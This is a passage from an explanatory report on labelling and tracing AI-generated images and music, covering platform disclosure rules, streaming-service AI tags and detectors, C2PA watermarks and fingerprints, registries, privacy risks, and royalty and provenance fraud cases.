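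Meta has since changed its policy, mainly by requiring more of the people who post. According to a Meta help page, the earlier rule required labels on realistic video and audio but not on images. On 2 December 2026, Meta extended the requirement to photorealistic images on Instagram and Facebook. *Instagram to stop recommending realistic AI-generated posts without labels* (Sunnetci, 2026) reports that Instagram will stop recommending posts it detects breaking the rule, and that accounts that repeatedly break it may also face restrictions. Creators can regain their reach by adding a label or winning an appeal, and Instagram says the label itself won't reduce a post's visibility.

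Instagram has also begun warning people before they post a file that contains signs of AI. This gives Tom a reason to fill in the field, which his music distributor never gave him. He would see the warning while he still had the picture in front of him, and he could lose viewers if he ignored it.

The prompt still appears only if a signal survives in the file. If the signal is gone, Instagram has to detect the AI content some other way before it can apply the penalty. Instagram admits that its systems miss some posts and expects to flag some wrongly. Hutchinson (2026), in *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling*, points out that stricter enforcement could produce more wrongful flags. The change is too new for an audit to have measured either kind of error.

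## Is AI-generated music being labelled through the same supply chain?

Instagram finds AI images partly by asking people to declare them and partly with detection software. Streaming services use the same two methods for AI-generated songs, and the declarations pass through the distributors that often leave out songwriters' details. AI songs are therefore the most direct test of whether music's supply chain handles a new kind of provenance metadata better than it handles those details. By late 2026 the chain could carry the declarations, but many uploaders had good reasons not to make them, and Apple and Spotify had begun running their own checks.

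### How a distributor declares AI use

When a distributor delivers a recording to a streaming service, it also sends a message with the title, ISRC, credits and terms of sale. Digital Data Exchange (DDEX), a music industry standards body, sets the message format. In an April 2025 statement to WIPO, DDEX said it had updated some of its standards so that a message could indicate whether AI had generated all of the music, part of it or none.

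The *XML reference* from LabelGrid, a music distributor, shows that the uploader declares any use of AI. The uploader chooses from one menu for the recording and another for the song, and sets the artwork separately. LabelGrid's software converts each choice to None, Partly or All. The menus distinguish "minor AI assistance only" from "AI generated material portions", but both become Partly. Individual credits use the same three values, so a message can show a human producer working with an AI vocalist.

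LabelGrid gives a track the higher of its two values, and a release the highest value among its tracks and artwork. Suppose Tom and Ruth used AI only to make the cover of "Tin Weather", and Tom declares this honestly. The track is labelled None, but the release is labelled All because of its cover. A service that displayed only the release's value would give listeners the impression that AI had made the song.

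The message also has fields for the song's ISWC and the writers' IPI numbers, but almost all deliveries leave them empty, so providing a field is not enough. But AI use should be easier to report, because uploaders usually know whether they used AI, while few know a co-writer's IPI number.

Spotify announced in September 2025 that it would use the DDEX disclosures. It began showing them in song credits on 16 April 2026, with DistroKid as the first participating distributor, according to We Rave You's *Spotify is now showing AI credits in song info* (2026).

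Accounts differ on whether Spotify made AI disclosure compulsory. *Why Can't This Just Work?* (Ghazi, 2026) calls the disclosure fields mandatory and reports that 15 major distributors and labels committed to them within weeks of Spotify attaching "real consequences". But The Local's *Sweden's Spotify introduces transparency measures to tackle AI abuse* (2025) reported at the time that the system was voluntary. The Local is probably right, since Spotify also said it did not intend to demote tracks with disclosures. The 15 commitments show that companies will adopt a new field, but they are poor evidence that penalties get people to fill it in.

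The streaming service also has to accept the AI fields. YouTube's delivery guide lists versions 3.4 to 3.8 and 4.3 of the DDEX format, but LabelGrid says the AI fields were added in version 4.3.1. If YouTube's list is current and exact, distributors can't use those fields to tell YouTube about AI.

### One song under several sets of rules

Apple introduced its own AI tags for artwork, tracks, compositions and music videos in March 2026, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Apple Music launches AI transparency tags*. In July, record-industry bodies announced two voluntary labels, "AI-Generated" and "AI-Assisted", described in IFPI's *Music community introduces new labelling program to distinguish generative AI* (2026). "AI-Generated" covers songs that AI generated entirely from a prompt and any recording with an AI lead vocal or a key AI instrumental part. "AI-Assisted" covers recordings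 made mostly by people, who must perform the lead vocal and main instruments. Neither label covers AI-written lyrics or compositions.

Deezer, a French streaming service, ignores declarations and instead tags songs that its own software identifies as fully AI-generated. The table shows what would happen to three songs under these rules if the uploaders were honest.

| Song | DDEX value for the track (LabelGrid) | Apple | IFPI | Deezer |
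|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI generates everything from a prompt | All | "Made With AI" | AI-Generated | Tag, if detected |
| AI sings with a human band | Partly | "Made With AI" | AI-Generated | Probably no tag |
| People perform a song AI wrote | All | "Made With AI" | No label | Probably no tag |

The law firm Venable (2026) argues that terms such as "AI-assisted" have to keep their meaning as they move between systems. At present they don't, so a distributor who knows only that a track's DDEX value is "All" can't tell which IFPI label to use, because AI may have made the whole recording or only written the song.

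### What a blank field means

A missing disclosure can mean that nobody used AI or that the uploader skipped the question. Interspace Music's *AI Disclosure Just Became a Delivery Field* explains that uploaders answer the question in their distributor's upload form, so a blank could also mean that the form didn't include the question.

Apple's specification originally made the AI tags optional, according to PPC Land's *Apple Music's new AI tags put the honesty burden on labels*. In *Apple’s New AI Transparency Tags Could Make the Situation Worse*, Anthony (2026) objected that Apple still took a missing tag to mean that no AI was used. Apple had also said the tags would be required for future deliveries, and Anthony pointed out that a missing tag might then mean that someone had failed to comply instead.

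On 20 August 2026 Apple told its partners that it required tags wherever AI had created "a material portion" of the content. *Apple Music Introducing 'Made With AI' Labels for AI-Generated Tracks* (Alston, 2026) reports that listeners would see the resulting labels later that year. *À son tour, Apple Music durcit le ton sur les morceaux générés* (Belfiore, 2026) reports that Apple also has a tool for checking the tags. But Schmahl (2026) questions how reliably Apple can enforce the rule against careless providers. Music made without AI still needs no tag, so a missing tag doesn't show whether a musician made the track without AI or dishonestly failed to disclose it.

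DDEX's format can partly avoid this, because an uploader can choose None. GEMA has a similar safeguard for songs. Its *Why do I have to confirm during the work declaration process* explains that members must tick a box to confirm that AI did not create the work on its own. Someone registering a wholly AI-written song then has to make a false statement, which probably deters a few people who would have been willing to leave a field blank.

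### What Deezer's detector finds

Since early 2025, Deezer has checked the music it receives with a classifier, a program trained to sort songs into categories. Water & Music's *Who's responsible for labeling AI music?* explains that such programs look for small flaws that generators leave in the sound. In a June 2025 paper, Deezer described peaks at particular frequencies characteristic of a generator's design, so its software can flag a song that nobody has heard before.

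Deezer's detector recognises music from the most prolific generators, including Suno, Udio and Riffusion, according to the company's announcement *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026). Deezer can extend the detector to other generators if it has suitable examples of their output, and it reports progress on detecting music from generators it has no examples from.

Deezer counted about 30,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day in September 2025 and 60,000 in January 2026, when they made up 39 percent of deliveries, according to Music In Africa's *AI-generated music surges on Deezer as synthetic uploads spike sharply*. Belfiore (2026) reported in *Deezer : plus de la moitié des titres soumis chaque jour sont générés* that they first passed half of daily deliveries in July. By October, Deezer was receiving nearly 90,000 a day, more than half of all deliveries on peak days.

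These tracks account for 1 to 3 percent of Deezer's streams, and Deezer judged up to 85 percent of those streams fraudulent in 2025. The fraud rate across its whole catalogue was 8 percent, according to Music In Africa's *Deezer ramps up fight against AI music fraud*. Deezer pays no royalties on streams it identifies as manipulated.

If 85 percent was typical, genuine listening to AI music made up about 0.15 to 0.45 percent of Deezer's streams. Apple similarly reports that more than a third of the tracks it receives are entirely AI-generated but get less than 0.5 percent of listening, according to AppleInsider's *AI songs are flooding Apple Music but nobody is actually listening*. Apple has its own detector, so the agreement makes it less likely that either company is badly wrong about the overall amounts.

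Songs made with some AI assistance are harder to detect than fully AI-generated ones, according to Deezer's chief executive. Deezer plans to let listeners remove fully AI-generated songs from their search results starting in December, but the filter won't apply to AI-assisted songs (Asharq Al-Awsat, *Deezer to Launch AI Music Filter as Survey Finds User Demand*, 2026).

### Missed songs and false accusations

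Simple changes to the audio, such as resampling or pitch-shifting, can defeat a detector. Water & Music notes that musicians often make these changes in ordinary production, so a detector can miss a song even when nobody tried to hide that it was AI-generated. New generators also keep appearing, and detectors take time to catch up.

Deezer's October announcement gives no error rate for its AI detector, and the effect of any error rate would depend on whether one counts the human tracks wrongly tagged as AI or the share of tags that are wrong. Suppose the detector correctly identifies 99 percent of AI tracks and 99 percent of human ones. On a day when Deezer receives 90,000 of each, it would wrongly tag 900 human tracks, and 1 percent of its tags would be wrong.

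The same detector does much worse when its results are weighted by streams. If AI tracks receive 200 of every 10,000 streams, the detector flags 198 of those and 98 of the 9,800 streams of human music, so a third of the flagged streams (98 ÷ 296) are of human music. This assumes errors are equally common among popular and obscure songs. In practice, a famous artist would probably get a wrong tag removed quickly, but an unknown one might wait much longer, and Deezer doesn't recommend tagged songs in the meantime.

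Small error rates also matter when a detector checks whole playlists. Wendel (2026), in *Deezer-Ipsos Survey*, reports that nearly 57 percent of more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer from other services in October had at least one fully AI-generated track in their playlists. In a separate survey, 74 percent of streaming users thought they had none. The 57 percent is hard to interpret without knowing how often the detector wrongly flags human-made tracks. If it did so for one in 1,000, about 39 percent of people with 500 tracks each, all human-made, would appear to have an AI track (1 − 0.999^500 ≈ 0.39). Deezer's true error rate may be far lower. Deezer also licenses its detector to other companies, so it benefits from evidence that they need one.

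### Reasons to stay silent

Tom left the songwriter field blank because he saw nothing to gain by filling it in. Someone uploading AI music may lose by being honest. According to Water & Music, TuneCore and CD Baby reject fully AI-generated tracks, so a truthful answer could stop the release. The download store Beatport has also banned such tracks. Bandcamp bans music made wholly or substantially with AI and asks users to report it, according to Briefly's *Apple Music doesn't want to trick you with AI songs*. Even artists who use AI openly may expect a backlash, and people who inflate their plays with bots have no reason to attract attention.

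Spotify's newer "AI Persona" label describes artists rather than songs, so a real singer who releases entirely AI-generated songs would presumably not get it. Carman (2026) reports in *Spotify asks artists to disclose whether they're humans or AI* that artists can identify their own profiles as AI-generated, but Spotify then stops recommending their songs in suggested playlists unless a listener chooses to receive them. This gives artists a reason not to disclose, so Spotify also looks for undeclared AI profiles itself and lets users report them. Artists can appeal.

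Apple is more cautious about acting on its detector's results. Apple's *Measuring Impact* explains that the company removes a song made on an AI platform when most of its plays are manipulated, and only after a person has reviewed the case. This gives some protection to artists whose music is wrongly identified as AI-generated, because removal also depends on how the song got its plays.

Distributors object to both disclosure and detection. Ghazi warns that distributors, labels and artists will find the rules harder to follow because streaming services handle disclosure differently. Many distributors also run detectors before delivery. They block genuine artists if the detector is too strict and damage their relations with streaming services if it is too lenient.

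Detection is better than declarations for finding wholly AI-generated songs, especially when the uploader wants to hide their origin. Declarations are more useful when AI made only part of a song, because the sound of a recording may not reveal that AI wrote the lyrics. But a declaration of "None" is weak evidence that no AI was used, because uploaders hiding their use of AI would choose it too.

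A content credential could remove the need to rely on the uploader's answer. Water & Music suggests that a generator such as Suno could attach a signed credential when it makes a track, and a distributor's software could use it to fill in the DDEX fields. Every program the musician used in between would have to preserve the credential, and the music industry has barely begun to adopt the standard.

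### Measuring how many uploaders disclose

Deezer's and Apple's figures count the AI tracks that arrive, not how many of them arrive with a disclosure. Apple is well placed to find out, because it collects tags and also runs a detector. It could take a month's deliveries and sort the tracks by whether the uploader declared them fully AI-generated and whether the detector agreed. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

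| | Detector flags the track | Detector does not |
|---|---|---|
| Uploader declares AI | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| Uploader does not | 36,000 | 59,000 |

Uploaders declared 10 percent of the tracks the detector flagged (4,000 ÷ 40,000), and the detector flagged 80 percent of the tracks uploaders declared (4,000 ÷ 5,000). If the detector found the same share of undeclared AI tracks, and every flag and declaration was correct, there would be about 50,000 AI tracks (40,000 ÷ 0.8), of which about 9,000 would be neither declared nor flagged. That estimate is probably too low, because people who hide their use of AI may also alter the audio to avoid detection.

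Researchers would need songs of known origin to measure the detector's errors. They could generate some, record others with human musicians, and make a third group that used AI only for the vocals or lyrics. They could then upload the songs through several distributors with accurate declarations, much as Indicator did with images on social platforms. Comparing what they entered with what each service received and displayed would show where disclosures disappear. Better software would help if distributors are dropping the disclosure field, but services will need checks or penalties if uploaders are leaving it blank on purpose.

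## Can a watermark or fingerprint recover a lost record?

A platform that removes the credential from a picture deletes only the copy inside that file. If somebody stored another copy, software may be able to find it from the picture itself. C2PA calls this connection a soft binding, which can be a watermark or a fingerprint. A watermark is a faint signal hidden in the pixels or sound that can carry a short identifier. A fingerprint is a compact description that software computes from the content and compares with a stored list, so nobody has to add anything to the file. Both methods can recover a record that was lost before the file reached the viewer, but only if somebody made the record and stored a copy.

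### From a stripped picture back to its credential

Suppose the newspaper's picture editor receives Tom's cover for "Tin Weather" as a copy saved from a social platform, without its manifests. C2PA describes in its implementation guidance how she could still get them back, provided that Tom's software had prepared for it:

1. Tom's editing program hides an identifier in the pixels before it signs the file. It records the watermark in the manifest, along with a fingerprint of the picture.
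2. The program stores a copy of the manifest in an online repository.
3. The platform compresses the picture and drops the manifest. The watermark is part of the picture, so it may survive.
4. The picture editor's software works out which kind of watermark to look for and reads the identifier.
5. The software finds the right lookup service and sends it the identifier.
6. The service returns the stored manifest.
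7. The software computes a new fingerprint from the picture in hand and compares it with the one in the manifest. The picture editor can also compare the picture with a thumbnail, if the manifest has one.

Step 4 is difficult because companies use different watermarks. A checker that tries the wrong method will miss the watermark, much as LinkedIn apparently missed the AI label in Meta's pictures by reading the wrong field. A checker might look only for its own maker's watermark, or it might try every method that C2PA lists for a category such as news. Some pictures may also carry a "signposting" watermark that identifies the other watermarks present.

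A recovered credential is weaker evidence than one that arrives with its file. The platform's compression has broken the hash, so only the watermark and the resemblance between the pictures connect the signed manifest to this copy. If somebody had painted out a small figure after Tom exported the picture, the manifest would not record it, and a fingerprint designed to tolerate small changes might still match. This hardly matters to a picture editor who wants to know whether AI made the picture, but it matters a great deal to a court that wants to know whether anyone has retouched it.

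C2PA recommends combining metadata, watermarks and fingerprints because each does something the others do badly. Metadata can hold a long signed history, but it is easy to lose. A watermark survives more kinds of copying, but it has room for little more than an identifier, and somebody could transfer it to another picture. Fingerprinting doesn't require preparing the file, so it also works for old photographs, but different pictures can have the same fingerprint. In C2PA's main design, software uses the watermark to find the record and the fingerprint to check it, and the signed metadata provides the history. If there is no watermark, software can search by fingerprint, and C2PA then recommends that a person review the result.

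The fingerprint check can also reject the right record. If somebody crops Tom's picture to half its width, the new fingerprint may differ so much from the stored one that a strict checker discards the manifest, even though it correctly identifies the picture as AI-generated.

Soft binding is probably easiest inside one organisation. C2PA's description of its lookup interface gives the example of a broadcaster that watermarks a freelancer's video before sending it through older software that strips the manifest. The broadcaster then reads the watermark, fetches the original manifest from its own repository and attaches it to a new manifest. It controls the watermark, the repository and the software at both ends, much as Warner controlled both halves of Led Zeppelin's records.

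### SynthID and the ISCC

Google's SynthID can identify an AI-made picture without using a repository. One neural network adds a pattern of small changes across the whole image, and a second estimates whether that pattern is present. Developers train the two together on copies that they have cropped, compressed or otherwise altered, so the networks learn patterns that tend to survive. A positive result suggests that a tool using SynthID made or edited the picture, but it doesn't by itself supply Tom's list of edits.

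SynthID watermarks text by slightly changing how a language model chooses among suitable next words. A secret key determines which choices the model favours, and the detector checks whether a long passage contains unusually many of them. A one-line answer or a passage with only one sensible wording provides little evidence for the detector.

An International Standard Content Code (ISCC) is computed from the file itself. DW Innovation's *Why Content Needs a Fingerprint, Not Just a Watermark* explains that anyone with the file can do this using open-source software, without registering or paying. A new distributor can give Tom's recording a second ISRC, but the same audio run through the same software should produce the same ISCC.

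DW Innovation, part of the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle, correctly argues that nobody can strip an ISCC because it isn't stored in the file. But the code can show where a picture came from only if somebody has published a signed statement about the picture under that code or a similar one. CommonsDB, an EU-funded prototype registry for public-domain and openly licensed works, had over 1.75 million such statements in May 2026, according to the main text of DW Innovation's article. A table in the same article gives "300,000+", which may be out of date.

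### What a survival rate leaves out

Ordinary processing damages watermarks. Compression discards fine detail, and cropping removes part of the signal and shifts the rest. A screenshot redraws the picture at the screen's resolution, and filming the screen with a phone adds glare and distortion. C2PA describes a watermark that survives both a screenshot and a social platform's processing, but this is a hypothetical scenario, not a test result.

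A claim that a watermark survives 90 percent of the time means little without the false-alarm rate, because a developer can raise the survival rate by accepting more false alarms. Suppose a detector checks 100 positions in a picture for a hidden pattern of ones and zeros. An unmarked picture will match the pattern at about 50 positions by chance. In a marked picture, each position has an 80 percent chance of matching after light compression, and a 70 percent chance after a screenshot followed by heavy compression. The developer must choose how many matches count as a detection.

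| Correct positions required | False alarms on unmarked pictures | Detected after light damage | Detected after heavy damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 of 100 | 1 in 3.5 million | 91% | 16% |
| 65 of 100 | 1 in 570 | Over 99.9% | 88% |

These percentages follow from the invented assumptions and don't describe SynthID or any other product. With the lower threshold, the developer could advertise 88 percent survival after heavy damage, but a platform checking a billion unmarked pictures a day would wrongly flag about 1.8 million of them. A useful test would report the survival and false-positive rates at the same threshold, separately for each kind of processing. It would also test combinations of processing, since a shared picture may go through several screenshots and platforms.

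### A thousand wrong attributions a day

Even a very accurate lookup service would make many mistakes at the scale of large platforms. Suppose platforms run a billion checks a day and one in every million returns the wrong record. That makes 1,000 wrong attributions a day. If another 100 million checks return the right record, only about one in 100,000 returned records is wrong, but each mistake could put an AI label on a genuine photograph or credit it to a stranger.

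A false-match rate of "one in a million" could be per comparison or per search. The per-comparison rate is much worse, because a fingerprint search compares one picture with many records. With one false match per million comparisons, a search of a million records has a 63 percent chance of producing at least one false match (1 − 0.999999^1,000,000 ≈ 0.63).

Balan, Gilbert and Collomosse (2025), in *Content ARCs*, criticise the ISCC's image code on similar grounds. They describe it as a decades-old method that misses small differences between pictures and has only 64 bits. They estimate the chance that at least two of *n* pictures share a code as:

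P(n) ≈ 1 − e^(−n²/2^65)

The chance that at least two pictures share a code reaches 50 percent at about 5 billion pictures. One shared code in a collection that size would do little harm, and a new picture would have only about a one in 3.7 billion chance of exactly matching an unrelated record.

Near matches are a more serious problem. A registry has to accept them because compression can change some of the bits in a picture's code. If it accepts codes that differ in up to four of the 64 bits, each stored code matches 679,121 possible codes, and the chance that a new picture falsely matches a record in a registry of 5 billion pictures rises to about one in 5,400. If it accepts up to eight different bits, a new picture will match an average of 1.4 unrelated records. These tolerances are illustrative, and the calculation assumes that pictures' codes are spread evenly. Real pictures often resemble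 each other, which would make false matches more common.

Longer codes greatly reduce chance matches, but they don't help software distinguish pictures that produce nearly the same description. Balan and colleagues note that PDQ, an open method that uses 256-bit codes, still produces false matches after small manipulations. They think fingerprints from trained neural networks work better but are hard to standardise, because the technology changes faster than standards bodies can agree. Companies may settle on a few open-source models, and a checker built for one may not work with another.

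Combining methods helps more than perfecting one of them. If a watermark lookup returns the wrong record once in a million checks, and a fingerprint comparison independently accepts one wrong record in a thousand, only one check in a billion produces a wrong attribution. Human review could catch many of the remaining mistakes, but it is more practical for a newspaper than for a platform, where reviewing 100 million results a day at ten seconds each would take about 35,000 people working eight-hour shifts.

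### What audio recognition did for songwriters

Music companies have used fingerprints for years. *Evaluating musical fingerprinting systems* (Porter, 2013) reports that audio fingerprinting can identify a recording from a short clip, even one recorded in a noisy public place. YouTube's Content ID compares uploads with reference files supplied by rightsholders, so it can recognise a recording that arrives with no title or ISRC. Pex, which sells recognition software, claims in *Music identification capabilities* that it can identify one-second samples and recordings played at half or double speed.

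Recognising a recording doesn't reveal who owns the song. Content ID can name an owner only if a rightsholder has supplied that information with the reference file. A fingerprint of Fleetwood Mac's "Dreams" won't identify another band's version, because the audio is different. Pex's *Next-gen MRT* says audio matching is "still not enough for songwriters" and recommends adding software that compares melodies and the sounds of lyrics.

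The MLC began using outside help of this kind in December 2023, when it announced a network of five matching companies (The MLC, 2023), chosen from more than two dozen candidates. Pex (2023) said it was the only music-recognition company in the initial group. In a December letter to the Copyright Office, The MLC (2025) said the companies match recordings to songs, confirm existing matches, look for other copies of recordings already matched, and identify non-musical audio so that The MLC can remove it from the royalty pool.

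Audio recognition should be especially good at finding other copies of the same recording. After Tom changed distributor, "Tin Weather" had new ISRCs that nobody had linked to the song. Recognition software could match the new studio file to the old one by its audio and reuse the old link. It would probably do the same for the edit without the swearing, once somebody had linked either copy of that edit to the song. The live version is a different performance, so it would need melody matching or a person who knew the song.

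The MLC's figures don't show how much the companies contributed. The overall match rate has risen only slightly since early 2024, and new registrations and reprocessing could account for the rise. But the companies may have contributed more than the rise, because the rate might have fallen without them.

Recognition can't repair many of the remaining failures. The MLC (2025) told the Copyright Office in July of that year that it had matched over 99 percent of royalties for recordings that had each earned more than $5,000 since 2021, and 63 percent for those that had earned less than $100. In an earlier filing, The MLC (2024) explained that the owners of songs on low-earning recordings had often never registered those songs, so software may identify such a recording perfectly and still find no registered song to match it to.

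The MLC has therefore also turned to distributors, which know the uploaders. By July 2025, about 116 had enrolled in a programme that helps it reach the owners of unmatched recordings, who often wrote the songs too. The MLC has also proposed letting distributors look up songs in its database at the start of distribution. This would link recordings to songs before release, instead of relying on recognition afterwards.

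Recognition could do more for AI labels than it has for songwriters, because the recovered manifest for Tom's cover already records that AI made the picture. But the generator or editing program has to store that manifest before the picture spreads.

The MLC's way of checking matches would also transfer well. It examines random samples and compares its own results with those of its matching companies. It declines to reduce their accuracy to a single score, which is reasonable, but it means outsiders can't tell how often the MLC pays the wrong person.

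### Who keeps the records?

A watermark that carries only an identifier is useful as long as somebody maintains the record it points to. Companies already run some repositories of these records. In Adobe's *CAI Soft binding resolution API*, for example, software reads an identifier from Adobe's TrustMark watermark and uses it to look up a manifest through Adobe's service. C2PA doesn't plan on a single repository and notes that vendors and industries are building their own.

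Paying for registries may be harder than building them. The law requires streaming services to pay the MLC's administration costs, which were $32.9 million in 2023, about 3 percent of the royalties reported to it. Most pictures generate no royalties from which a registry could take 3 percent. An AI company can treat the cost as part of its product, a group of news organisations can share it, and the European Commission can fund a prototype. None of these arrangements guarantees funding in thirty years, when a historian might want the record.

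If the company behind a repository closes and nobody takes over its records, the identifiers in its pictures no longer lead to any record. If the company also kept its watermark reader secret, nobody can even read the identifiers. Publishing the reader software solves only the second problem. Creators can protect themselves better by storing manifests in several repositories, which C2PA's lookup design allows. A registry could also agree in advance to hand its records to a public archive. Even a preserved manifest may fail a later check, as the credential on the Arizona Secretary of State's picture did after a year.

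A central registry would give every checker one place to search and make duplicate records easier to find. But everyone would have to agree on who ran it and who paid, and the Global Repertoire Database collapsed over roughly those issues. Balan and colleagues consider a single worldwide registry impractical and prefer separate registries with a shared point of entry, possibly using a blockchain to store the links between identifiers and records.

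A federated design like this avoids choosing one owner, but the checker has to find the right registry. A watermark can help by identifying the service that issued it. A fingerprint doesn't reveal where its record is, so software may have to search every registry. If it searched 20, each with one false match per million searches, the billion daily checks would produce about 20,000 false matches instead of 1,000. Federation still looks more realistic for credentials than a single registry, because no law has given one organisation the job and the money as Congress did for The MLC. Its success will depend on someone maintaining the directory that connects the registries.

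### Lookups that reveal too much

C2PA's interface lets a checker submit a picture, its web address, or only its watermark or fingerprint. Sending only the watermark or fingerprint avoids uploading a private file, but if it matches a stored record, the registry's operator can still tell which picture somebody is looking at. A browser that automatically checked every picture would give the operator a detailed account of what its user reads.

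C2PA recommends telling people before a lookup happens, for example by letting them start it themselves. That protects their privacy, but someone who doesn't suspect a fake has no reason to start one. A platform could avoid much of this conflict by checking each picture once, when somebody uploads it, and showing the result to everyone. The registry would then learn what people had posted to the platform, but not who had viewed it.

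People who make pictures or videos face a different risk. If an organisation removes a human rights worker's details from a video but an earlier manifest is still in a repository, the watermark or fingerprint could lead a stranger to those details. C2PA acknowledges this danger and recommends that creators be able to remove stored records or choose which ones the public can search, and that soft bindings remain optional. But Kaye and Dixon warn that products could override C2PA's privacy guidance.

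An optional system will miss many files, just as the optional songwriter field missed Ruth. The privacy risk varies by file, though. An AI company could store a record by default if it showed only that the company's generator made the picture, because that reveals very little about the user. A camera's record may include a time, a place and sometimes a name, so the photographer should decide whether anyone can recover it.

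## What changes when people want the record removed or falsified?

Ruth wants streaming services to know that she co-wrote "Tin Weather", because she gets paid when they do. Even though songwriters gain by being identified, neglect left hundreds of millions of dollars in royalties unmatched. A mark identifying a picture as AI-generated can be lost through the same neglect, and anyone passing the picture off as a photograph is also trying to get rid of it.

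Provenance records will therefore probably do worse than music's when people want to deceive. A news agency or camera maker that wants people to see its credentials could do better than songwriters have. Ruth depended on Tom, his distributor and her publisher to complete her record, whereas an agency signs its own pictures, can store spare copies of the manifests, and has good reason to complain if a platform strips them. Many people are somewhere in between, like Tom, who doesn't mind whether anyone knows that AI made his cover. Music's experience of neglect is the best guide to what will happen to his mark.

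Deceivers sometimes post under their own names. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, recall that Donald Trump shared fabricated images in 2024 that suggested Taylor Swift supported him. The Decoder's *Microsoft's research argues AI media authentication doesn't work reliably* mentions that the White House shared a doctored image of a protester. In both cases everyone knew who had posted the picture, so a credential naming the account would have added nothing. A record of how the picture was made could have helped.

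### Two frauds against the royalty system

Music also had adversaries, but they added false claims instead of removing true names. In 2017 Jose Teran and Webster Batista began using a company called MediaMuv to claim other people's music through YouTube's Content ID system. Teran admitted that the two had falsely claimed more than 50,000 titles. They received about $23.4 million, according to the US Department of Justice's *MediaMuv L.L.C. Principal Guilty of Stealing Millions in Music Royalties* (2023).

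Their scheme depended on gaps in other people's records. According to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Copyright ID Scammers Must Pay Artists $3.3m Restitution*, Batista admitted that they looked for Latin music that nobody was yet earning money from on YouTube. If a song's owner had already claimed it, the men would probably have faced a dispute instead of receiving a payment. MediaMuv had no direct access to Content ID, so it went through an intermediary that YouTube trusted. In some cases the men used forged documents that supposedly came from the artists, according to TorrentFreak's *U.S. Indicts Two Men* (2021).

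A federal court in Arizona sentenced Teran to 70 months in prison and Batista to 46. TorrentFreak's *‘Lead’ YouTube Content ID Scammer Sentenced to 46 Months in Prison* notes that the list of falsely claimed songs had passed 75,000 titles by the time of Batista's sentencing. Roughly 800 artists came forward, and the court ordered restitution of $3,365,352.85, about 14 percent of what the men had received. Some of the other owners may still not know that anyone collected their money.

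Michael Smith, a musician from North Carolina, obtained hundreds of thousands of AI-generated songs, uploaded them to streaming services and used bots to play them billions of times. The US Department of Justice's indictment, *United States of America v. Michael Smith* (2024), includes his own calculation from October 2017. He had 1,040 bot accounts, each able to play about 636 songs a day. At half a cent a play, that came to about $1.2 million a year.

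Smith's supplier sent him audio files named with random letters and numbers, and their contract made Smith responsible for the metadata. He gave the songs titles such as "Zygotic Washstands" and credited them to artists such as "Calm Baseball" to make them seem to come from real musicians. The contract also gave him full ownership of the songs, so a registration naming him as the owner could have been accurate. He lied about the performers and the listeners, and music's identifiers aren't a check on either.

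A distributor questioned one of Smith's songs in March 2018, and a streaming service accused him of fraud a year later. He denied it each time and carried on until 2024. The MLC noticed irregularities in his streaming data and withheld the royalties, according to Music Business Worldwide's *This US musician allegedly generated $10m using bots*. The MLC became suspicious because of the pattern of plays, not because a code was missing or malformed.

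The indictment alleged that Smith had obtained more than $10 million. In March 2026 he pleaded guilty to one count of conspiracy to commit wire fraud and agreed to forfeit $8,091,843.64 (Help Net Security, *Fake AI songs streamed billions of times, netting fraudster $10 million*). On 6 October a judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison (US Department of Justice, *North Carolina Man Sentenced To 18 Months In Prison*, 2026). *Music industry welcomes eighteen month prison sentence for streaming fraudster* (Cooke, 2026) reports that prosecutors had wanted closer to four years and describes the case as the first US conviction of a streaming fraudster.

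Both frauds made money because the system paid people according to its records. Forged content credentials are worth little while most people ignore credentials, but they could become very valuable for the same reason once newspapers, insurers or courts ask fewer questions about signed pictures. Access to a trusted party also helps a forger a great deal, as MediaMuv needed only one intermediary to make tens of thousands of false claims. A camera with a flaw like the Nikon Z6 III's offers a similar advantage because it can sign many fakes.

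### Removing, weakening and forging marks

Someone who wants to mislead people about a picture's origin can remove its metadata, weaken its watermark, add a false mark to a genuine picture, or use a generator that never marks its output. Some of these are much harder than others.

Removing metadata takes no skill. All eight platforms in The Washington Post's test removed the credential from an ordinary upload, so a deceiver can often just post the picture. Because platforms also remove credentials from honest users' pictures, a missing credential now looks normal. It would look suspicious if nearly all of those pictures arrived with their credentials.

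A watermark is harder to remove, and the attempt can leave traces. *Removing the Watermark Is Not Enough* (2026) examines six published removal methods and reports that, for all six, trained detectors could tell the processed pictures from clean ones. A platform could treat those traces as a reason for suspicion even when it can no longer read the original watermark.

The test conditions favored the defenders, though. The researchers trained a separate detector for each removal method, using examples of its output, and a platform facing a new method would have no examples to learn from. On a large platform, false alarms could also easily outnumber real cases, because few uploads would have had a watermark deliberately removed. Some of the removal methods, however, worked only on pictures from one generator, Stable Diffusion 2.1.

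People may also add a false mark to discredit genuine content. A politician photographed taking a bribe would benefit if the genuine photograph carried an AI watermark. Microsoft's *Media Authenticity Methods in Practice* calls this kind of deception a "sociotechnical provenance attack" and warns that it can make authentic content appear synthetic, or the reverse.

Researchers have shown that some watermarks can be forged without the secret key. *SemBind* (2026), which proposes a defence, assumes an attacker who can use the generator like any other customer, has at least one watermarked picture and knows how the watermark works. Security researchers usually make the last assumption because methods tend to leak, and a sound design should stay secure as long as its key is secret.

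Poor picture quality is not a dependable sign that a watermark was forged. *Rethinking Forgery Attacks on Semantic Watermarks in Black-Box Settings* (2026) examines one family of attacks in which successful forgeries on existing pictures typically score below 24 decibels on a standard measure of image fidelity. At that level the average pixel error is more than 6 percent of the full brightness range, which a careful viewer may well notice. But *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images* (2025), a survey, describes another approach that causes false detections with changes too small to see.

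Other attacks create a new AI picture that carries a company's watermark, even though the company's generator didn't make it. The label "AI-generated" would then be correct, but an investigator who trusted the watermark might blame the wrong company for, say, a sexual image that its generator would have blocked. This research mostly concerns watermarks that a generator builds into the random noise it starts a picture from. SynthID, as Google describes it, works differently, so these results don't show how easily anyone could forge it.

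People can also obtain real signatures for false content. Kaye and Dixon report that researchers used C2PA to sign forged images of driving licences, credit card numbers and pregnancy tests, the last of which someone might use to demand paternity payments. They also describe a media company that announced a "verified" video with content credentials and later issued a correction because a social media user had edited in parts of an older, unrelated video.

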